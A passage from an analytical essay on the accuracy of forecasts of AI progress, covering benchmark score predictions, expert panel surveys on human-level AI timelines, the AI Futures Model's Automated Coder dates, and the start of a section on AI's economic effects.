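| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |

The last column divides the change the median forecaster expected by the change that occurred. For Cybench, the median forecaster expected a rise of 27 points and the score rose by 47, which gives 57%. A forecast of no change gets 0%, a perfect forecast gets 100%, and a figure above 100% means forecasters expected too much change. Every forecast in the table was far closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change. Comparing the forecasts with an extrapolated trend would be a harder test, but several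 benchmarks were too new to have much of a trend.

OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best scores to about 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Measured from these higher scores, forecasters expected almost twice the improvement that SWE-bench Verified saw. The share of FrontierMath's improvement that they expected hardly changes, at 96%, but that accuracy is partly luck. The median forecast was around 30% too low before o3 and around 10% too high afterwards, and these errors offset each other when Epoch AI pooled the two groups. Before o3, FrontierMath had existed for about a month and the best score was close to zero, so forecasters had almost no trend to extrapolate.

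The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of them depend on live web pages. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%. Under the original figure, the share of change foreseen would have been 85%. The RE-Bench result is based on one model and five of the seven problems.

Forecasters' written reasons explain some of the misses. On Cybench, several reasoned that hacking competitions are hard instead of extending the existing trend. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected companies to train hard for a famous test and the score to rise quickly to about 90%, where earlier benchmarks had levelled off. Companies did train for it, but the best score reached only about 81%.

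### Revenue and the choice of scale

Revenue has the lowest share in the table, but that share depends on the units. It may therefore be weak evidence that broad economic quantities are harder to predict than single abilities. Companies' revenues tend to grow by multiples, so a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling counts the same, suits them better. Revenue was forecast to grow by a factor of 3.4 and actually grew by a factor of 6.5. On the log scale, the forecast captured ln(3.4) ÷ ln(6.5), or about 66%, of the growth.

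That is higher than Cybench's 57%, which is measured in percentage points. Cybench falls to about 52% on a log-odds scale and rises to about 67%, level with revenue, on a plain logarithmic scale. Revenue was therefore the worst forecast, the second worst or tied for worst, depending on the choice of scale, which the survey's organisers never had to make.

The participants' ranges avoid this difficulty, because whether a range contains the outcome does not depend on the scale. For each question, between 111 and 149 participants gave an optional range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

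| Target | Intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

The average is 81% for the five benchmarks, almost exactly what it should be. It is 58% for revenue, so revenue surprised people more than any of the benchmarks did. But each row reflects only one outcome, and one unusual year for two companies is enough to produce a low figure.

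Forecasters underestimated revenue partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. Many participants seem to have expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue reached $30.4 billion, about 4.8 times the corrected starting figure.

Participants did no better on two other kinds of question about the wider world. They estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Participants also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem.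 The share rose from about 0.45% to about 0.63%, so they predicted almost nine times the actual increase.

The benchmark forecasts are good evidence that people can predict scores a year ahead when they have recent results to extend. However, the participants were unusual in that half of them expected human-level AI by 2030, and a group that always expects fast progress will look accurate in a fast year. Optimism alone does not explain the result, because this half's benchmark forecasts were slightly less accurate than those of participants who expected human-level AI later, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

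### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys the same people every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, and the institute asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. For most quantities, each person gives a central forecast and a range. Across all such questions, about half of the variation came from individuals' uncertainty and half from disagreement between them, so the median alone does not show the wide spread of opinion.

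In the summer of 2025, the median expert expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected it to reach 90%. The best score was 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the forecasting panel in August 2025, had himself forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030.

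Some of that rise comes from fixes to the test. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems in June 2026 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). It had earlier treated 57% as the real maximum for the old version of Tiers 1 to 3, which the panel forecast. By that conversion, the 40.7% at the end of 2025 corresponds to about 71% on a test without faulty questions, and 94% on such a test corresponds to about 54% on the old version. If Todd's figure is for the corrected test, as its date suggests, models gained about 23 points in 2026, not 53. The experts still underestimated progress, because 71% was already close to the 75% they expected for 2030, although no model could have scored 75% on the version they were asked about.

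The panel also forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, from a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030. Todd, whose own forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

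This forecast, made about one year ahead, failed. It was harder than the AI Digest questions, partly because the set of problems was small. According to a note under the institute's post, the relevant set had only 15. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one of them, and GPT-5.2 then solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, and a model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more of the 15 about one time in six. Luck could therefore explain some of the jump, but hardly all of it.

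The other difficulty is that a score near zero gives little indication of how fast it will rise. Suppose the best score on a benchmark goes from 2% to 4% in a year. Three years later it will be 10% if it keeps adding two points a year, or 32% if it keeps doubling. Todd says he made the mistake of not treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equal in size to a rise from 10% to 20%.

METR's time horizon had a longer record, but forecasters could extrapolate from either of two trends. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, about eight months away. The longest at that time was 1.5 hours. If the 80% horizon grows at the rates METR has found for the 50% horizon, it will reach 3.3 hours by the end of the year if it doubles every seven months, or 6 hours if it doubles every four months.

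| Forecast for the end of 2026 | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Median member of the public | 3 hours |
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours |
| Todd | 6 hours |

The panel's medians match the slower trend, and Todd's forecast matches the faster one. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By late October, Todd thought his forecast was on track.

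He gives the same reason for most of his misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one. Extending a trend is simple only when people agree on which past period to use. Most of these trends had changed about a year earlier, and forecasters who gave more weight to the longer record did worse.

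The panel also underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd may have overestimated revenue, with a forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, put the largest company's revenue at only $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

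Todd's comparison may overstate how consistently forecasters underestimate progress. A forecast that a record score will be 75% in 2030 can prove too low as soon as a model passes 75%, but it can prove too high only in 2030. Forecasts that people can score early are therefore mostly ones that were too low. This bias matters less for forecasts with near deadlines, and those for the end of 2025 and 2026 were also mostly too low. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss and judged some of his own informal statements.

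### A mathematics problem

The largest miss on record is a forecast of when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. AI Impacts asked about an unsolved problem of this kind in its 2024 survey, described in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

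Less than two years later, on 5 September 2026, a group of AI agents at OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the flow of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. They proved that the equations sometimes break down. Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that there were around 10,000 agents. According to an OpenAI account that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the work took about 88 hours, and converting the proof into a form that a computer could check and then checking it took another 17.

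Respondents may have given 2026 some probability even though their median was 2054. The LEAP panel's answers are more informative because they attach probabilities to dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), from August and September 2025, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave no more than 10%.

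Someone who knew the history of the prize but nothing about AI would have given similar figures. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years. If solutions keep arriving at that average rate, the chance of at least one more within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25).

| By the end of | Chance of any solution at the past rate | Median expert, with AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% |
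| 2030 | 19% | 20% |
| 2040 | 46% | 60% |

Experts probably did not calculate this, although many of those who gave low probabilities mentioned that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years. That was a reasonable baseline, but it did not account for a change in who, or what, was working on the problems. Todd himself had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Solving any one of the seven Millennium problems was enough, so respondents who pictured the average problem would have given too late a date. OpenAI took advantage of this by trying all the open problems at once.

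How a question resolves can also depend on its exact wording. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper describes the result as joint work by mathematicians and AI models. That fits the LEAP question, which allows for substantial assistance, but may not meet Metaculus' independence condition.

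The 2016 survey contains an earlier example of the same miss. Its respondents gave a 10% chance that AI could prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal by 2026, and an even chance by 2066. In the 2022 survey, the date for an even chance was 2037. Levermore's 2023 scoring counted the 2016 answer as a success, because AI had not yet managed the task and respondents had given it a low probability. In 2026, the 2066 date looks 40 years too late, though giving a 10% chance to an event that then happens is not by itself a mistake.

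Forecasters of this problem had less of a trend to extrapolate than in any of the other cases, because an unsolved mathematical problem has no score that rises from year to year. The nearest trend was in benchmarks such as FrontierMath, and panel members disagreed over whether it was relevant. Those who gave high probabilities pointed to rising benchmark scores and Olympiad medals. Those who gave low ones replied that contest questions have known solutions, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without result. Todd had also expected a wider gap between answering questions with known answers and finding new ideas. Someone who had correctly forecast 94% on FrontierMath would still have had to guess how high the score needed to be before a model could prove something new.

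## Forecasts of human-level AI

Forecasting human-level AI requires deciding which abilities count as human-level and predicting when AI will have all of them. Most of these forecasts give dates in the 2030s or later, so researchers cannot score them yet, but they can check whether the forecasts contradict each other, how much the dates change from year to year, and how wide the ranges are. They can also score some early predictions whose dates have passed.

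### Predictions whose dates have passed

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That deadline passed in 1985, and machines still cannot do all the work people can.

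Simon's broad prediction has missed by more years than his chess prediction, but it also looked further ahead. Chess took 40 years instead of 10, four times as long as he expected. The broad milestone has taken 61 years so far instead of 20, about three times as long. His narrow forecast was also very wrong, but two predictions by one optimist can't show which kind of target is harder to forecast.

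In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions, made over several decades, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it about 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to non-experts', and recent predictions were similar to those that had already failed. If predictions made decades apart all put human-level AI about twenty years away, they give almost no information about when it will arrive.

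Published predictions are a biased sample, because people who predict a striking date have more reason to publish. Surveys reduce this bias by asking everyone in a defined group the same question.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts runs the largest series of such surveys, which began in 2016. In October 2023 its researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

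Some respondents predicted when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others predicted when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were to consider feasibility, not adoption by employers, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

The two questions describe nearly the same event. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. But the combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

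1,714 people answered the question about tasks and a different 774 answered the one about occupations, so no respondent contradicted themselves. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average, and the gap must come mostly from differences between the questions.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several reasons in their preprint for the difference between answers to the task and occupation questions. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, people had estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought more obstacles to mind. Some people may also have thought of physical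 work only when they read about occupations, or may have estimated when employers would replace people, despite being told not to.

When asked which jobs would be automated last, respondents most often named computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). The respondents were computer scientists, so they may have overestimated the difficulty of work they knew well.

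The forecast for all tasks also conflicts with the forecasts for single tasks. Researchers gave AI an even chance of doing every task better than people within 24 years, but of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. A machine that can do every task better than people should be able to do the hardest one, so the date for all tasks can't sensibly be earlier than the date for any one of them.

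### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varied how people gave their answers. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents stated how many years it would take for there to be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI had reached the milestone. In the fixed-years framing, they stated the chance that AI would reach it within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for occupations. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median raw answers.

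| What respondents gave | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Survey respondents put an even chance of AI doing every task 20 years away under one framing of the question and 40 years away under the other. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the figures became 17 and 34 years. The framing had the same effect in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so the surveys give them equal weight, and the 2047 date combines two quite different answers.

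To combine answers, the researchers first fit a curve to each person's three points to show how the probability rises over time. They used a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers and so can't always pass through three points. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that pass through all three points and found that the combined forecast hardly changed.

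The method for combining the curves matters much more. Suppose five people put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. For 2100, they give 10%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100%, so the mean is about 75% and the median is 95%. Averaging the probabilities lets a confident minority raise the early ones and lower the late ones. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean answer for how long until AI has an even chance of doing every task was 1,310 years.

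The published dates use the mean. Adamczewski pooled the answers on tasks and occupations, gave the two questions equal weight, and took the median.

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's figure of 2110 for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116. The table shows that one set of answers can support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. He thinks it makes sense to combine the two questions, but he has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. Of the seven papers he checked that cited the survey's dates, six gave only the date for tasks and none gave only the date for occupations, so most readers see the earliest of the three dates.

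Respondents also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. For the automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100, the answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, with few close to the average.

### How the survey dates have moved

The three surveys used almost identical questions, so their dates are comparable.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
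|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks moved by only a year. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that this made the milestone about eight years closer. So respondents were not just repeating a fixed number of years, as they seem to have done for narrower tasks, whose dates mostly moved later over the same period.

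Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released and the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier. The date for occupations, which had moved 28 years later by 2022, moved 48 years earlier. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but researchers from the new ones gave similar answers to those from the old ones, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change. The dates for 32 narrow tasks moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. A smaller shift is natural because most of those tasks were less than ten years away, but the date for tasks had been 38 years away, so its 13-year shift was still much larger in proportion.

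Forecasters can also change their minds while the overall average stays steady. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a 2019 survey, found no significant overall change in forecasts since 2016. But among people who had also taken the 2016 survey, the group's forecast for human-level AI had moved from 2062 to 2076.

The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts summarized their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates moved earlier again. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also expects a larger impact from AI than it did before. In 2025 and again nine months later, its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

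A careful forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If someone gives human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040 and expects next year's evidence to raise that to 40%, they should say 40% now. A long run of revisions in the same direction can therefore mean that forecasters react too slowly to evidence, but it can also result from one big surprise that took several surveys to show up. Scored benchmark forecasts from the same years mostly underestimated progress too, which fits the first explanation slightly better.

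Prediction markets and models based on computing power give earlier dates than the surveys. By early 2026, their central estimates were in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

### Definitions and the last task

Forecast dates differ partly because definitions of human-level AI differ. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave an even chance by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075, of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A machine that could do every profession better and more cheaply than people would be a much harder milestone to reach. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz calls the AI Impacts definition a very high bar, partly because it covers physical as well as intellectual work.

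Suppose a forecaster expects AI to do 95% of all tasks by 2032, and the remaining 5% are physical jobs such as surgery and wiring houses. By 2032, AI would meet a definition of human-level AI that requires most tasks, but it would not meet one that requires every task until robots could do the last of the physical jobs. Requiring every task can also make the overall chance low even when the chance for each task is high, as the earlier calculation for 20 tasks showed.

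Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, forecast when AI will be able to do most text-based tasks. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 such tasks, taken from a US government list of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The researchers project that, if recent trends continue, the best models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard by 2030, with success rates of 88% to 97%. Extending the 60% and 70% figures on a log-odds scale gives about 92% at the start of 2030, which is within that range.

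The improvement was gradual and spread over many tasks, so the forecast is based on a long, smooth trend. It can't be converted directly into a date for human-level AI, because minimally sufficient work is a lower standard than outperforming people and the list excludes tasks that language models can't attempt.

Forecasters may also misjudge which task AI will be able to do last. In 2023, researchers predicted that AI would be able to wire a new house in 17 years and solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 27. An AI system solved such a problem less than three years later. If AI can do the task that looked hardest 24 years early, a forecast that depends on the last task can change a great deal when forecasters learn which task that is.

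### One panel at short and long range

The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question covers only non-physical work, and AI can fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and still qualify. Its threshold should therefore be easier to reach than the AI Impacts milestone for tasks, but its median forecast of 2050 is three years later. The comparison is loose because different people answered the two questions.

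The date of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On the same condition, the median expert gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives rough overall chances.

| By | Chance if AGI arrives this century | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

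The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057. The middle half of the distribution runs from 13 to 39 years after the survey, so a planner using it would need to prepare for a wide range of dates. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047, also assuming arrival this century.

The three groups in the same panel gave similar forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, with medians all between 3 and 3.5 hours. They disagreed much more about when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours, with medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Both questions were about the 80% horizon, so a longer lead time was enough to spread the forecasts out.

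The experts' two answers also imply very different rates of progress. Their forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 matches a doubling every seven months, but going from there to 8 hours by 2030 implies a doubling only every two and a half to three years. If they had expected the seven-month pace to continue, they would have forecast 8 hours in 2027. Either they expected progress to slow sharply right after 2026, or they answered the second question without working it out from the first.

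Because the panel itself will decide whether AGI exists, its results must be worded carefully. On another question, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of rapid progress. A report first presented this as the probability of that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected it after criticism recorded under its *Introducing LEAP*. An expected share of the panel can be very different from a probability. For example, a forecaster who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario sees no chance that a majority will.

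### Tying a milestone to a component

Forecasters can get a more precise date by linking the milestone to a component with a measurable trend, as the AI Futures Project does in its AI Futures Model. The model's first main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The original version of the model started with METR's time horizon. Its makers chose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, estimated how much computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) would produce it, and predicted when developers would get there. They had good measurements of the trend but had to guess the required horizon. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years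 to one, because a new AI model had impressed him, and had lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

By a rough calculation, lowering the target from three working years to one and the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by about two years. If a working year is 2,000 hours and the starting point is 1.5 hours, three years is about 12 doublings away and one year is about 10.4. Twelve doublings at 5.5 months each take about five and a half years, and 10.4 doublings at 4 months each take about three and a half. This calculation leaves out the model's assumption that doublings may get faster.

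In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assumed that the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes when one assumption changes.

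| Assumption | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three estimates | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift is only 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| The gain doubles every 8 months | 4.2 | June 2029 |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by only about three and a half months, because growth is fast by then. This is the method's main advantage, since nobody knows exactly what the threshold should be. Its weakness is that today's uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April, while METR's study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its estimate was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

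Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated AI companies' revenue and found that all three methods gave similar dates, which they considered somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the time horizon, uplift and revenue all rose during the same boom.

### The dates in 2026

The project moved its dates later after publishing its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, then moved them earlier again in 2026. The table gives the median dates for an Automated Coder.

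| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Kokotajlo's date moved by about two years in roughly eight months. In April, he and his colleagues attributed the change mainly to new time horizon measurements. METR had switched to version 1.1 of its test, and newer models had stayed on the faster trend. The group also cited the rapid growth in revenue from coding agents and the confidence of researchers at AI companies, to which they gave little weight.

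The three forecasters share a model and most of their data, but their uncertainty differs widely. In August each gave dates for a 10% and a 90% chance. Kokotajlo gave January 2027 and April 2030, Halstead gave January 2027 and January 2050, and Lifland gave June 2027 and October 2070. Their 10% dates are within five months of each other, but their 90% dates span about 40 years. All the dates assume that companies go as fast as is technically possible.

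In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

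Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. One way to get this figure is to take 80% of the twofold acceleration on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7. Doing the same with the ends of METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4.

Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. The whole team now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with AI at that level would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2029 at 50%. The team also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive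 work before 2028.

They reached the new date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index | July or December 2027 |
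| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method simulates many futures, discards those that don't show a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, and takes the median date from the rest. Adding an estimate of the speed-up in May makes that date later. This is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model is right. But the remaining simulations come from the tail of the model's distribution, and the model had just made a badly wrong prediction for reasons Lifland and colleagues could not establish.

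A small surprise can be strong evidence against a model. Suppose a forecaster assigned 90% probability to a model under which an event had a 4% chance, and 10% to an alternative under which it had a 40% chance. If the event happens, the probability of the alternative rises to 53% (0.04 ÷ 0.076). Even if the first model is updated to reflect the event, its predicted date should then get less than half the weight in the overall forecast.

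The other methods don't depend on the model in the same way, but they share inputs. Several use figures from Anthropic, and METR's report influenced the team's new dates more than any other source. A mistake in that report would shift most of the results together. Other forecasters also revised their dates in response to it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remained sceptical. By 19 November, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) was reporting that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

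The revision may turn out to be right. It is also one of the few forecasts in this area that people can check soon, because the new date is so close. Forecasts from surveys with medians in the 2040s can't be checked for decades.

### Forecasts without a sharp date

A forecast can be useful without naming a particular year. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches the risks of advanced AI, writes that its researchers would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. This forecast is hard to score because "uncomfortable" has no number attached, but a government can still learn from it that waiting for certainty is risky.

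In *FAQ*, Grace defends the surveys on similar grounds. The answers showed that AI researchers were not confident the technology was safe, contrary to what many people had assumed. Governments also have to make decisions that depend on the pace of AI, and if they ignore researchers' rough guesses, they will rely on somebody else's, often without saying so. She doesn't consider the forecasts highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

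For many decisions, the median date hardly matters. Suppose one forecaster's median for human-level AI is 2035 and another's is 2055, but both give a 15% chance that it arrives by 2031. A government that needs five years to set up a system for testing AI should make the same choice under either forecast. Adamczewski therefore recommends reporting two points on the probability curve, such as the years by which human-level AI has a 20% and an 80% chance of arriving, instead of the median alone.

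This defence relies on the near-term probabilities being fairly reliable, but they also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, the median answer under the fixed-years framing was a 10% chance of AI doing every task within ten years. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answers were 10% within five years and 50% within twenty, which implies roughly 23% within ten. A government that acts when the probability passes 15% would therefore act only if it used the fixed-probabilities answers.

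## Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy

A forecaster who knew when AI would reach human level would still have to estimate how much the economy would grow as a result. That depends on how much work AI can take on, how quickly employers adopt it, how much money they save, and whether the work left to people limits growth. Most economists estimate the effect either by multiplying a few averages from studies of individual tasks or by building a model of the whole economy and simulating what happens as machines do more of the work.

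### From tasks to output

Multiplying averages relies on Hulten's theorem. If a new technology makes an activity slightly cheaper, the theorem implies that total factor productivity (TFP) across the economy rises by the percentage saved multiplied by the activity's share of GDP. TFP is output relative to all the labour and capital used to produce it. For example, if AI cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 10% and bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP, TFP rises by 0.2%.

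The economist Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem with four inputs:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

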